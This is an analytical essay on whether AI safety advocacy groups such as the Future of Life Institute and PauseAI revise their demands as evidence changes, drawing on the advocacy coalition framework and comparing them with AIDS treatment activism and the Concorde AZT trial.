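# Can AI safety advocacy organizations change their demands when the evidence shifts?

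## What does it mean for an advocacy group to change a demand because of evidence?

AI safety advocacy organizations press governments and companies to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Their public campaigning is recent. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. By May a small protest group had formed and was demonstrating outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Some groups now ask for a pause, which would halt development of AI systems above some level until stated conditions are met. Others want a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all domains), or regulation such as mandatory safety tests.

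The case for each of these demands rests on claims about what AI systems can do and how much harm they might cause, and such claims can go out of date within months. This raises the question of whether the groups change their demands when the evidence changes. Changing a demand is not good in itself, since a group may do it to please a donor, and a group may also be right to keep the same demand for years.

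### The kinds of organization

Mobilizing groups work mainly by organizing many people to protest, write, vote or volunteer. The best known is PauseAI, which was founded in the Netherlands in 2023 and consists of one international entity, several national groups and many local communities. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore runs, is a separate legal entity, as she noted in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. Stop AI, formed in Oakland in 2024, seeks a ban on human-level general AI, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

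Expert-led groups work mainly through research, drafting and briefing officials. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied the risks of superintelligence long before the current campaigns, and the Center for AI Safety organized the statement on extinction risk that AI company leaders signed in May 2023.

Mixed groups do both kinds of work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) makes research grants, advises legislators and gathers signatures for open letters. ControlAI, which operates in Britain and the United States, drafts bills and runs public campaigns.

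Public First Action is an electoral group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set it up in 2025, and by October 2026 it had spent about $24 million on that year's races.

These labels describe where a group puts most of its effort, and they overlap. PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers as well as more than 5,000 calls and emails it has prompted. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) announced a rally of about 90 people at the Brandenburg Gate and also publicized the support of 153 professors for an appeal for an AI safety agreement. ControlAI is the hardest to place because it reports both that more than 110 British lawmakers support its campaign and that constituents have sent over 160,000 messages through its tools.

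### The layers of a position

An advocacy group's position has at least five parts, and evidence can bear on one of them without affecting the others.

An advocacy group's ultimate goal is the outcome it wants, and its demand is the specific action it publicly asks governments or companies to take. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour describe ControlAI's goal as averting extinction by superintelligent AI and its demand as an international prohibition on developing such AI. Someone could share that goal but think the prohibition is a poor way to reach it.

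A threshold is the measurable level above which a demand applies, such as a test score or an amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Many demands also have an exit condition, the stated circumstances in which the group would accept lifting its pause or ban. According to its *FAQ*, PauseAI's condition is that people know how to build provably safe AI and have such systems under democratic control.

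The supporting argument is the reasoning and data that a group offers for its demand. PauseAI cites survey figures in which AI researchers put the chance of very bad outcomes at 14% on average, with a median of 5%, and compares this to boarding an airplane whose engineers expect a 14% chance of a crash. Tactics are the methods a group uses to press its demand, such as protests, briefings, lawsuits and advertisements. Groups can split over tactics while making the same demand. In *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, the international body broke with its American namesake over public attacks on the character of people who work at AI companies. Both still want a pause, so the split was not a change of demand.

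### Which layer should give way first?

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s, partly because they thought existing theories neglected the role of scientific and technical information in politics. The framework treats policy as a contest, often lasting a decade or more, between coalitions of officials, campaigners, companies and researchers who share beliefs and coordinate what they do.

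Each participant's beliefs come in three tiers. Deep core beliefs are very general values and assumptions about the world, such as the importance of justice. Paul Cairney, quoted in the web note *deep core beliefs*, likened a change at this level to a religious conversion. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one field of policy. They cover what the problem is, how serious it is, and broadly what governments should do about it. Secondary aspects are narrower judgments about particular instruments, rules and administrative decisions.

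*The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) predicts that an actor will give up secondary aspects of its beliefs before admitting weaknesses in the policy core. This is because people have limited capacity to process information, so they filter it through their existing beliefs, most strongly when a finding threatens the core. A coalition can easily accommodate awkward findings by adjusting a detail.

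The layers of a campaign's position map onto these tiers roughly as follows.

| Layer | What a change would look like | Nearest tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimate goal | The group turns from preventing extinction to protecting jobs | Deep core for the value, policy core for the belief that AI threatens it |
| Demand | A pause becomes a licensing scheme | Policy core or secondary, depending on the group |
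| Threshold | A limit on training compute falls to a tenth of its old level | Secondary |
| Supporting argument | The group drops a survey it used to cite | Secondary for single figures, policy core for the main claim of danger |
| Tactic | Protests give way to briefings | Secondary |

A demand is hard to classify as either a secondary aspect or part of the policy core. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, studied fracking in the Swiss canton of Neuchâtel and coded both "moratorium" and "ban" as secondary aspects, two of fifteen policy instruments. On that reading, a pause on AI is also an instrument, and a group should be fairly ready to exchange it for a better one. But Moyson (2016), in *Policy learning over a decade or more and the role of interests*, places preferences about a field's key policies in the policy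 core, and quotes Sabatier and Weible on how such preferences unite allies and divide opponents. Moyson's classification seems to fit PauseAI better, because the group has put its demand in its name, while the Swiss coding seems to fit better for an expert-led group with a dozen proposals on its website.

If a pause campaign moves its threshold, that is little evidence of unusual open-mindedness, because under the framework almost anyone can be expected to make that kind of change. Giving up the pause itself would be stronger evidence.

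It is unclear how far to trust this prediction. Weible and Nohrstedt report mixed results from tests of how stable coalitions and their beliefs are, and they cite a study by Larsen and colleagues that found opponents learning from one another about policy core beliefs as well as secondary ones. The framework may also fit young fields badly. Ingold and colleagues surveyed organizations involved in three new Swiss policy questions (fracking, food waste and antibiotic resistance) and grouped them into clusters twice, first by policy core beliefs and then by preferred instruments. The two sets of clusters did not match. In the fracking case, the smaller cluster on core beliefs held six green groups and parties, the smaller cluster on instruments held four opponents of a ban, and no organization belonged to both. AI policy is also young, so a group's demand may be only loosely connected to its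 deeper beliefs. However, the Swiss study surveyed each field only once, so it cannot show which beliefs organizations later gave up.

The framework is also difficult to apply because it concerns what people believe, while a campaign's record consists of what it publishes. A group's staff may change their minds years before they update its website. In work on offshore wind, summarized in Policy & Politics' *Advancing policy scholarship*, Aerang Nam measures the beliefs that organizations express in public and finds that these vary in scope and intensity with the type of organization, even among allies.

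### A test for evidence-driven revision

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith call their version of changing one's mind policy-oriented learning: "enduring alterations of thought or behavioral intentions that result from experience". That is too broad for the present purpose, because it includes learning which slogans work and which senators return calls. An evidence-driven revision is a change of demand caused by new information about capabilities, risks or policy effects. A change of demand counts as one if it meets four conditions:

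1. The new information came before the change.
2. The group cites the information as a reason.
3. Rival causes (money, a political opening, outside pressure, new leadership) do not explain the change as well.
4. The demand moves in the direction the evidence points.

Dates usually show whether the evidence came before the change in demand. It is also easy to check whether the group publicly cited the evidence, but a citation alone proves little, because a group that changed course for other reasons will look for a respectable reason to give. Ruling out other causes takes most of the effort.

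Money is the most obvious reason, other than evidence, for a group to change a demand. Pechmann and Hinkel argue in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Policy & Politics, 2026) that studies of coalitions concentrate on beliefs about the good of society and overlook beliefs about short-term benefit to the actor. Moyson tried to measure the effect of self-interest among 376 people from 38 organizations who had taken part in opening Belgium's rail and electricity sectors to competition. Their policy preferences moved over time toward whatever had benefited them or their employers, though the influence was limited. It was also unrelated to how much importance people said they gave to their own interests, which suggests that a campaigner's sincere assurance that money played no part cannot establish that it didn't.

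Evidence is rarely the only possible cause of a changed demand, because alarming evidence tends to attract donors, reporters and sympathetic politicians at the same time. The test is therefore which explanation fits better. The details of the revision can help: if it follows the specifics of a new finding, the finding probably influenced it at least partly, whereas wording that matches a pending bill probably has more to do with the bill.

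In an invented example, the Compute Limit Campaign asks governments on 1 February 2025 to forbid any training run above 10²⁶ operations. On 12 May, a government testing institute reports that models trained with a tenth of that compute break into test networks as often as models above that limit. On 30 June, the campaign lowers its threshold to 10²⁵ operations and cites the report. The campaign still has the same director and has gained no large donor, and no relevant bill is pending. The change passes all four parts of the test.

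If a senator had introduced a bill with a limit of 10²⁵ on 20 May and asked the campaign to endorse it, the order of events and the citation would be the same, but it would be much less certain that the evidence caused the change. An internal draft of the new demand from the week before the bill would help show why the campaign changed its position, as would seeing whether it kept to 10²⁵ after the bill failed.

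### Strengthening and relaxing

The campaign in the example strengthened its demand by revising it to ask for more restriction. Relaxing a demand means revising it to ask for less. Suppose that in March 2026 the same institute reports that a new safeguard stops nearly all of the break-ins by models below 10²⁶ operations, and two outside teams confirm the result. If the campaign leaves its threshold unchanged, it will have responded to evidence of danger but not to evidence of safety.

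If an advocacy group has only ever strengthened its demands, that is weak proof that it is open to evidence. It may weigh evidence fairly and have seen a run of bad news, or it may ask for more whatever the news is. Only its response to evidence pointing toward safety could show which is true. There is some reason to suspect the second explanation, since Weible and Nohrstedt report that learning within a coalition tends to reinforce its members' existing beliefs. A record of only relaxing demands is also weak proof, because the group may have been drifting toward what officials or funders find comfortable.

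A group can relax one part of a demand while strengthening another. FLI asked for a short pause on many systems in its 2023 letter and an indefinite ban on a few in its 2025 letter, which relaxed the demand's scope but strengthened its duration. Each change needs to be checked against the evidence separately.

### When no change is the right response

The Compute Limit Campaign might have a good defense for its silence in 2026. If it set its limit mainly out of fear that people would lose control of AI systems, a safeguard against network break-ins would be little reason to raise the limit. But then the campaign would need to explain why break-ins were reason enough to lower it the year before.

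Real campaigns make a similar defense. PauseAI's FAQ, written with GPT-4 in mind, says the group does not consider current models an existential threat, and that most of the next ones probably won't be either. The group fears more powerful systems that developers may build later. If so, it already expected existing chatbots to get through a year without causing a disaster, and such a year gives it no reason to relax. Faster progress does matter to its case, because the urgency depends on how soon the dangerous systems might arrive. So a group can consistently react to a surprising leap in capability but not to a year without disasters.

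If harmless behavior by today's systems never counts against the demand, the group needs to name something that would, and "provably safe" is a high bar with no agreed test. Discounting that behavior also becomes harder to justify as models grow stronger, since each generation is closer to the systems the group is worried about. Judging an unchanged demand therefore requires checking whether the new evidence concerned the claim on which the demand rests, and whether the group had identified that claim before the evidence came in.

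### What might predict revision

Three features of a group plausibly predict whether it revises its demands: its funding, its membership and its theory of change. A group that depends on a few donors may risk its income if it adopts a demand they dislike or keeps one they have abandoned. Revision may feel like betrayal when holding the group's position is part of how members see themselves and one another. A related hypothesis in the framework is that leaders of groups united by a cause are less free in the positions they express than leaders of groups united by material interests. A theory of change is a group's account of how its activities lead to the outcome it wants. If that account relies on credibility with officials, defending an outdated claim may hurt the group, while a group that relies on crowds may be hurt by complicating a simple claim.

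## What have AI safety groups demanded since 2023, and what have they changed?

FLI and PauseAI have both left a fairly full record of what they have demanded and when. FLI publishes a new letter or declaration every year or two and leaves the old ones online, while PauseAI keeps rewriting a single proposal. Both groups have changed their demands since 2023 but have seldom said why.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

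The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols to ensure that systems built under them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. About 31,800 people have signed it.

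No company paused. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, told The Guardian (2023) six months after the letter that he had not expected it to stop companies from working toward more powerful models. He therefore cannot have learned much when they didn't pause, which matters when interpreting FLI's later changes.

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and many others signed the one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement sets a goal and describes how serious the danger is, but it contains no demand, threshold or exit condition, which is presumably why the heads of AI companies could sign it. Hardly any new finding could make it out of date, but it also gives governments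 nothing specific to enact.

FLI's next major demand, its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports development and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. FLI's list of letters dates the statement to September 2025, and its launch announcement is dated March 2026, but Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025.

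The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A company could train many models far stronger than GPT-4 without breaching a prohibition on superintelligence. Hardin also writes that the signatories want controllable AI tools "rather than slowing down AI development", whereas the 2023 signatories wanted companies to step back from a race to ever-larger models.

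Observers described the new demand differently. Bloomberg Law called it a ban, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it only required adequate safety measures and was neither a ban nor a moratorium "in the usual sense". By contrast, the blogger thezvi called the 2023 text "an actual pause letter" in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

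The longer duration comes fairly close to meeting the test for evidence-driven revision. Hardin cites leading experts who think superintelligence is less than ten years away and who warn that nobody knows how to control it, and both claims support a halt with no fixed end. But the control problem was just as unsolved in 2023. That March, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that FLI's letter did not go far enough and that the pause should be indefinite. FLI may have been persuaded by an existing argument rather than by new evidence.

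The evidence that new findings led to the narrower scope is weaker. By 2025 people had used models stronger than GPT-4 for well over a year without a catastrophe, which would have been a good reason to stop asking for a halt at that level, but Hardin does not mention it. The same issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid work. That result also fits a demand about future systems better than one about existing systems, but FLI did not cite it.

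A more likely explanation is that FLI wanted a broad coalition. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. Such a group can more easily agree to ban something that does not exist yet than to halt work on products many people use. On the same day, FLI released a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

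It is also doubtful that the 2025 statement replaced the 2023 letter. FLI has made several demands at once since at least October 2023, when it published a joint letter on licensing AI with the youth group Encode Justice. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024), dated May 2024, opposed AI that poses large-scale risks and favored AI "built to solve real human problems", so FLI had contrasted useful tools with dangerous systems more than a year before October 2025. The 2023 letter's web page still invited signatures in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026), issued on 8 June after Anthropic urged companies to consider slowing or pausing, described the 2023 letter as a call for "a similar pause" that had gone unheeded. FLI seems to hold both positions and to promote whichever fits the circumstances.

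The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, and FLI announced it in March. The prohibition on superintelligence is one of its 33 principles. Others would require labels on AI-generated content, tests of chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts, and criminal penalties for some executives. One principle goes further than the 2025 statement and would forbid companies to design AI systems that can improve themselves autonomously, even if those systems are not superintelligent. The declaration also slightly lowers the bar for allowing superintelligence, from a consensus that it "will be done" safely to a consensus that it "can be done" safely. FLI did not comment on this change.

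The organizations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) probably account for most of the additions. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as ControlAI and PauseAI. The principles on children, families and jobs closely match these groups' concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (2026), the announcement of 4 March, also describes a campaign in five states. New evidence of harm may also have contributed, since companion chatbots had become a public worry, but the declaration contains no findings that would let anyone trace a principle to its source.

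### PauseAI's proposal, version by version

PauseAI began by asking for a summit. According to the list of events on its website, it demanded "a summit to pause AI development" when it protested at Microsoft in Brussels on 23 May 2023 and in London's Parliament Square that June. The British government held an AI safety summit in November 2023, but the summit did not pause AI development.

The group then asked for more from the summits. In the 9 October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) wanted them to produce a treaty that every United Nations member would sign. In the 4 February 2025 version, PauseAI (2025) wrote that the summits had "not been effective at producing anything legally binding", and that ordinary treaties are slow and prone to vetoes. It now asked for a faster process that no single country could block and that included the United States and China.

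This is the clearest evidence-driven revision in the record. The summits came before the change, the group cited their results, no other cause is apparent, and the new demand addresses the fault the group had found. But the evidence was about the effects of policy, not AI itself. It was also easy for a protest group to accept, because the failure of polite diplomacy supports the view that stronger measures are necessary.

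The same rewrite changed the headline. In October 2024 PauseAI asked for a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4". In February 2025 it asked for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems". The definitions beneath the headline changed much less:

| | October 2024 | February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the definition covers | Systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | "General AI models" |
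| Size | More than 10¹² parameters | More than 10¹² parameters |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Capability | Expected to exceed GPT-4 | Expected to exceed 86% on MMLU |
| Separate line for approval of training runs | For example, 10⁹ parameters | For example, 10⁹ parameters |

A model falls under the definition if it crosses any one of the thresholds for size, compute or capability. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. PauseAI had removed GPT-4's name from the proposal but kept the capability threshold at roughly GPT-4's level, which OpenAI had reported as 86.4% on MMLU.

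In September 2025 PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from a shorter public statement that more than 700 people had signed. It explained in its newsletter that some readers took the word as a prediction that researchers would soon learn to build safe AI. "Our position has not changed," it wrote, and it invited signatories who disliked the edit to withdraw their names.

The explanation is credible. PauseAI's *Core Positions*, which derive from a document of 1 September 2025, include the claim that researchers will very likely not solve the problem of keeping AI systems consistent with human values within the next decade. If a pause has to last until they do, PauseAI itself was expecting a pause of ten years or more, and "temporary" was misleading. The newsletter also announced a grant from FLI, but nothing in it connects the grant to the edit, and a complaint from readers explains the edit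 well enough.

The history of the word "temporary" also shows how much of a campaign's published text may be accidental. An older, undated build of PauseAI's website called the proposal a "temporary pause" on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The word was absent from the October 2024 headline but appeared in the February 2025 one. It was still in the summary of the proposal in a build that listed events from February 2026, five months after the group had dropped it from the statement. The version dates are also unreliable. The October 2024 text describes only the British summit as past, although a second had met in Seoul that May. The February 2025 text counts three summits, although the third opened in Paris six days after the date at the top of the page.

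Three documents from 2026 show the demand changing again. In its charter of 26 March, PauseAI (2026) calls for a pause "until binding international safety standards are in place". This condition appears easier to meet than the older one, because a government might adopt binding standards before anyone knows how to build safe superintelligence. But the charter describes how the federation works, and the group may not have intended to relax its demand.

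The most recent dated version of PauseAI's proposal, from 5 April 2026, would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system even if that system is safe (PauseAI, 2026, as quoted by an outside research database). Earlier versions asked for "strong democratic control" without saying how it would work. The proposal used to compare limits on publishing AI algorithms to the ban on illegal pornography, but now compares them to limits on dangerous biological research. It still cites the same range for American public support for a pause, 64% to 69%, as it did in October 2024. The quoted passages do not include the definitions, so it is uncertain whether the numerical thresholds of February 2025 still apply.

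In mid-2026 Matilda da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, wrote in a fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, that the group asks for a binding treaty, "never a unilateral pause". Yet both the 2024 and 2025 proposals had said that individual countries "can and should" act at once, above all the United States or even California alone. Da Rui and Fournes make the point in a list of ways the movement could fail, to counter the story that the West would pause and China would win. So the group relaxed its demand to avoid a political attack, not because anyone had found that a national pause would do harm.

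Demands vary somewhat among PauseAI's national chapters. On its page *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern*, the German chapter asks for an agreement to stop the development of superintelligent AI. It quotes FLI's 2025 statement and offers MIRI's draft treaty as one way to do this. Superintelligence is a much narrower target than every model above GPT-4's level, and the chapter may have borrowed it from its allies.

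### How a pause became a rollback

In March 2023, GPT-4 was the strongest model available to the public. A limit set just above it would have barred companies from training the next generation of models, but nobody would have had to give up a product. Most people understand a pause to mean this kind of limit.

Companies then trained and released stronger models. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, and models above 86% on MMLU had also become common. The threshold had not moved, so the same wording now had a different effect. If it applied only to training, companies could keep running their existing models, but any new model would have to be weaker than those already in use. If it also applied to deployment, companies would have to withdraw systems that their customers relied on. PauseAI's proposals also require approval for deployment,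 but they do not say what should happen to models already on the market.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so PauseAI's compute line of 10²⁵ was below GPT-4 from the start. The gap widens every year. If, for illustration, the compute used to train the largest model quadrupled each year from 2023, it would reach about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026. PauseAI's line would have fallen from half the size of the largest training run to less than a hundredth of it in three years.

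Another reason the capability line covers more developers over time is that, as PauseAI notes in both versions, better hardware and algorithms make it steadily cheaper to train a model of a given ability. Small companies and university groups become able to train models that reach a score that once required one of the world's largest computing clusters. The separate approval requirement starts even lower, at a suggested one billion parameters, which is fewer than the 1.5 billion in GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019.

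A group could defend keeping a limit that existing models have passed. If GPT-4 was nearly as powerful as a model can safely be, the limit is still right and the companies were wrong to exceed it. Raising the limit each time they exceed it would also reward them for ignoring it, and the campaign would end up asking for a pause at whatever level the industry had reached.

PauseAI can't easily use the first of these defenses, since it did not consider the models of GPT-4's time an existential threat. The line makes more sense as a margin of safety around systems whose behavior nobody had yet seen, but such a margin should depend on what people learn about those systems. Millions of people have now used models above the line, and researchers have tested them at length. The results may justify keeping the line or moving it in either direction, but PauseAI would need to explain which and why.

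CFG, a think tank in Brussels, committed in advance to relaxing part of its position and said what kind of evidence would be enough. Its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* used the same threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2024, chosen to mark the frontier beyond which nobody knew how capable or safe models were. A note at the top says that the threshold should rise if developers release models above it and these turn out to be safe. The note doesn't say who would judge a model safe, which would be the hard part in practice.

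PauseAI's February 2025 headline instead uses a relative description, "the most powerful general AI systems," which keeps up with the industry and so never refers to an old model. The definitions under it, however, use fixed numbers. A reader of the headline would think that PauseAI wanted to stop the next frontier model, but turning the definitions into law would stop nearly all serious work on general AI. The group cites polls about a pause, which do not measure support for this broader policy.

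### The changes, classified

The table sorts the main changes by which layer of the group's position changed and in which direction. The last column shows whether each change meets the four-part test for evidence-driven revision.

| Group and dates | Change | Layer | Direction | Reason given | Evidence-driven? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLI, 2023 to 2025 | From all models above GPT-4 to superintelligence only | Demand and threshold | Relaxed | None for the change | Not shown; a broader coalition explains it as well |
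| FLI, 2023 to 2025 | From six months to no fixed end | Demand and exit condition | Strengthened | Superintelligence may be less than ten years away and nobody can control it | Partly |
| FLI, 2025 to 2026 | 32 principles added to the prohibition | Demand | Strengthened | AI threatens jobs, families and self-government | Not shown; new allies explain most of it |
| PauseAI, 2024 to 2025 | From a treaty through summits to a faster process without single-country vetoes | Demand (the route to a pause) | Neither | Summits produced nothing binding | Yes |
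| PauseAI, 2024 to 2025 | "More powerful than GPT-4" becomes "most powerful general AI systems" | Demand (headline) | Relaxed in the headline only | None | Not shown |
| PauseAI, 2024 to 2025 | "Exceed GPT-4" becomes 86% on MMLU | Threshold | Almost none | None | No |
| PauseAI, September 2025 | "Temporary" removed from the statement | Demand (wording) | Strengthened in tone | Readers misunderstood the word | No |
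| PauseAI, March 2026 | Pause lasts until binding standards exist | Exit condition | Relaxed on its face | Legislation needs time to catch up | Not shown |
| PauseAI, April 2026 | Coalitions of countries may veto even safe systems | Demand and exit condition | Strengthened | Unknown | Cannot tell |
| PauseAI, by mid-2026 | No more calls for one country to pause alone | Demand | Relaxed | Avoids the charge that China would win | No |

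Neither group strengthened its demands every time it changed them. When they asked for less, they were adjusting to allies or critics, or they gave no reason. Neither group ever cited evidence of greater safety as its reason for relaxing a demand.

The groups were much quicker to use new evidence in their arguments and tactics. In the newsletter that dropped "temporary", PauseAI reported that GPT-5 could complete half of a set of tasks that take a person two hours and 17 minutes, and presented this as proof that progress had not plateaued. Da Rui and Fournes describe a rapid-response system that PauseAI first used when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos in 2026. In both cases, PauseAI told its supporters about evidence of greater capability but did not change its demand. That is reasonable if the group had already expected such progress.

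### Did the details move first?

PauseAI's beliefs about the danger of AI have been as stable as the advocacy coalition framework would suggest. The group wrote in 2025 that its goal of a global pause was the same as when Joep Meindertsma founded it in May 2023. The numbers in its proposal are secondary aspects, which should have been the easiest part to change. But they were the same in February 2025 as in October 2024, even though the group rewrote the headline above them and the treaty process around them.

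Neglect may explain the unchanged threshold better than conviction does. Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in about three years and does not typically write policy. The group advertised for a policy director in September 2025, but in mid-2026 it still listed the post among the things it would do with more money, to make its "asks rigorous". A small staff with protests to organize will rewrite a headline that thousands of people see and leave alone a definition that few supporters read. If so, little can be inferred from the unchanged threshold about whether PauseAI would resist evidence that the line is in the wrong place, though it does suggest that nobody had the job of checking.

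FLI is harder to fit to the framework. Within three years it changed both the scope and the duration of its main demand, while keeping its goal of avoiding large-scale risks. This is a bigger change than the framework predicts if a pause is part of FLI's policy core, but an ordinary one if a pause is only a means to that goal. The second reading seems better, because FLI was founded in 2014, long before it asked for a pause, and has always had other work.

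Da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI, too, sees the pause as "an instrument, not our end goal", and they promise to support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerges. But they also argue that a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies and "needs one clear, defensible demand". That argument is a reason to keep asking for a pause regardless of the evidence about AI.

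## How have older campaigns responded when the evidence turned?

The AI campaigns are less than four years old, so nobody knows how they would respond if evidence went against them for a decade, but some older campaigns have been through that. AIDS activists, opponents of nuclear power and critics of vaccines all faced findings that undercut a claim or demand they had made, and an American charity founded to fight polio had to decide what to do once a vaccine worked. These campaigns differ in the evidence they faced, which layer of their position changed, how long that took, and what happened to their membership and funding.

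### AIDS activists and the demand for faster drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT, the first drug against HIV, on 20 March 1987. Four days later ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, held its first big demonstration, on Wall Street, according to Treatment Action Group's *TAG at Ten* (2012). Doctors had little else to offer, and most patients expected to die within a few years. Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) recounts that treatment activists wanted the FDA to accept less proof in an emergency, companies to supply experimental drugs to patients outside clinical trials, and researchers to design trials that patients would willingly join.

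Officials objected that nobody would enter a trial if they could get the drug without one. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a San Francisco activist group, replied that the restrictions were already spoiling the trials. Patients were bribing their way in, pooling their pills in case some were placebos, and dropping out when they learned they were on one. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research program, accepted the argument in 1989 and backed a "parallel track" that would give drugs free to people who could not join a trial.

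In 1992 the FDA went further and adopted accelerated approval, which let a company sell a drug based on a surrogate marker, a laboratory measurement thought likely to predict whether patients would do better. The usual marker was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. In return, the company had to promise further studies to show that the drug kept people healthier or alive. The activists had won most of what they had asked for, on the assumption that a rising CD4 count meant a longer life.

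They had already revised one smaller demand. In 1989 ACT UP's New York chapter called for an end to placebo trials that needed "body counts" to prove that a drug worked. Jim Eigo, one of its leading treatment activists, at first saw no need for placebos. By 1991, after two years of meetings with government statisticians, he accepted them for short trials that could settle an important question quickly. He changed his mind because the statisticians persuaded him that a placebo was sometimes the fastest way to get an answer patients needed, not because of any new finding about AIDS.

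### A split over tactics

On 22 January 1992, members of the New York chapter's Treatment and Data Committee left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). The group's *TAG at 30* puts their number at twenty. TAG later broke with other activists over evidence, but evidence did not cause the 1992 split.

The immediate dispute was over whether to keep meeting with officials. Women in ACT UP had to hold a sit-in to get a single meeting at Fauci's institute, while the mostly male treatment committee met its staff routinely. Some of the women proposed a six-month moratorium on such meetings. Mark Harrington, a leader of the committee, could not understand why activists would give up access they had fought for. The dispute reflected a broader disagreement about whether to concentrate on drug research or also take on unequal access to health care. Epstein describes similar splits in San Francisco,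 Chicago and Portland. Both sides still demanded fast access to drugs.

The split did make it easier for TAG to change its mind later. David Barr, who also left, recalled running "a participatory democracy with nine hundred people in the room". TAG was far smaller and more exclusive. The group's own *A Word About TAG* describes about 50 activists, most of them living with HIV. When they came to doubt the movement's main demand, they did not have to persuade hundreds of people before changing position.

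### The Concorde trial

The strongest evidence against the activists' assumption came from Europe. *Concorde* (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994) reported on 1,749 people in Britain, Ireland and France who had HIV but no symptoms. Between October 1988 and October 1991, researchers randomly assigned 877 of them to start AZT at once and 872 to take a placebo until they fell ill or their CD4 counts stayed low. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking AZT. The median follow-up was 3.3 years.

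| Result | AZT at once | AZT deferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated survival at three years | 92% | 94% |
| AIDS or death within three years | 18% | 18% |
| Share of time before illness spent on AZT | 81% | 16% |

The difference in survival was small enough to be due to chance, but CD4 counts were clearly higher in the group treated early. AZT had raised CD4 counts without improving survival. This weakened the case for early treatment and, even more, the case for accelerated approval, because the FDA was licensing drugs based on CD4 counts.

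The researchers published preliminary results in April 1993. Two months later, at a conference in Berlin, an American team reported on a trial that compared AZT, a related drug called ddC, and both together. The share of patients who became seriously ill or died was 42% on AZT, 43% on ddC and 39% on the combination, and again the differences were not significant. The lead researcher, Margaret Fischl, emphasized a subgroup with higher CD4 counts that seemed to benefit from the combination. TAG's members had hoped for that result, but they attacked the analysis from the conference floor because Fischl had not randomized patients by those subgroups.

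Activists disagreed sharply about Concorde. People who already thought AZT was poison said the trial had proved them right. Project Inform and the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, which favored early treatment, looked for flaws and pointed out that the dose was twice what doctors were by then prescribing, and that many people in the deferred group had started AZT before falling ill. The second objection is fair, because such switching can hide a real benefit. But the final report showed that the two groups had still used very different amounts of the drug, so switching is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

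Funding from AZT's maker does not explain which groups accepted the result. The company, Burroughs Wellcome, gave Project Inform $150,000 in 1992 and TAG a smaller sum. TAG also arranged a $1 million grant from the company to an AIDS research foundation. Project Inform kept defending early treatment, while TAG concluded that nobody had shown that AZT helped people without symptoms.

### "Not so fast"

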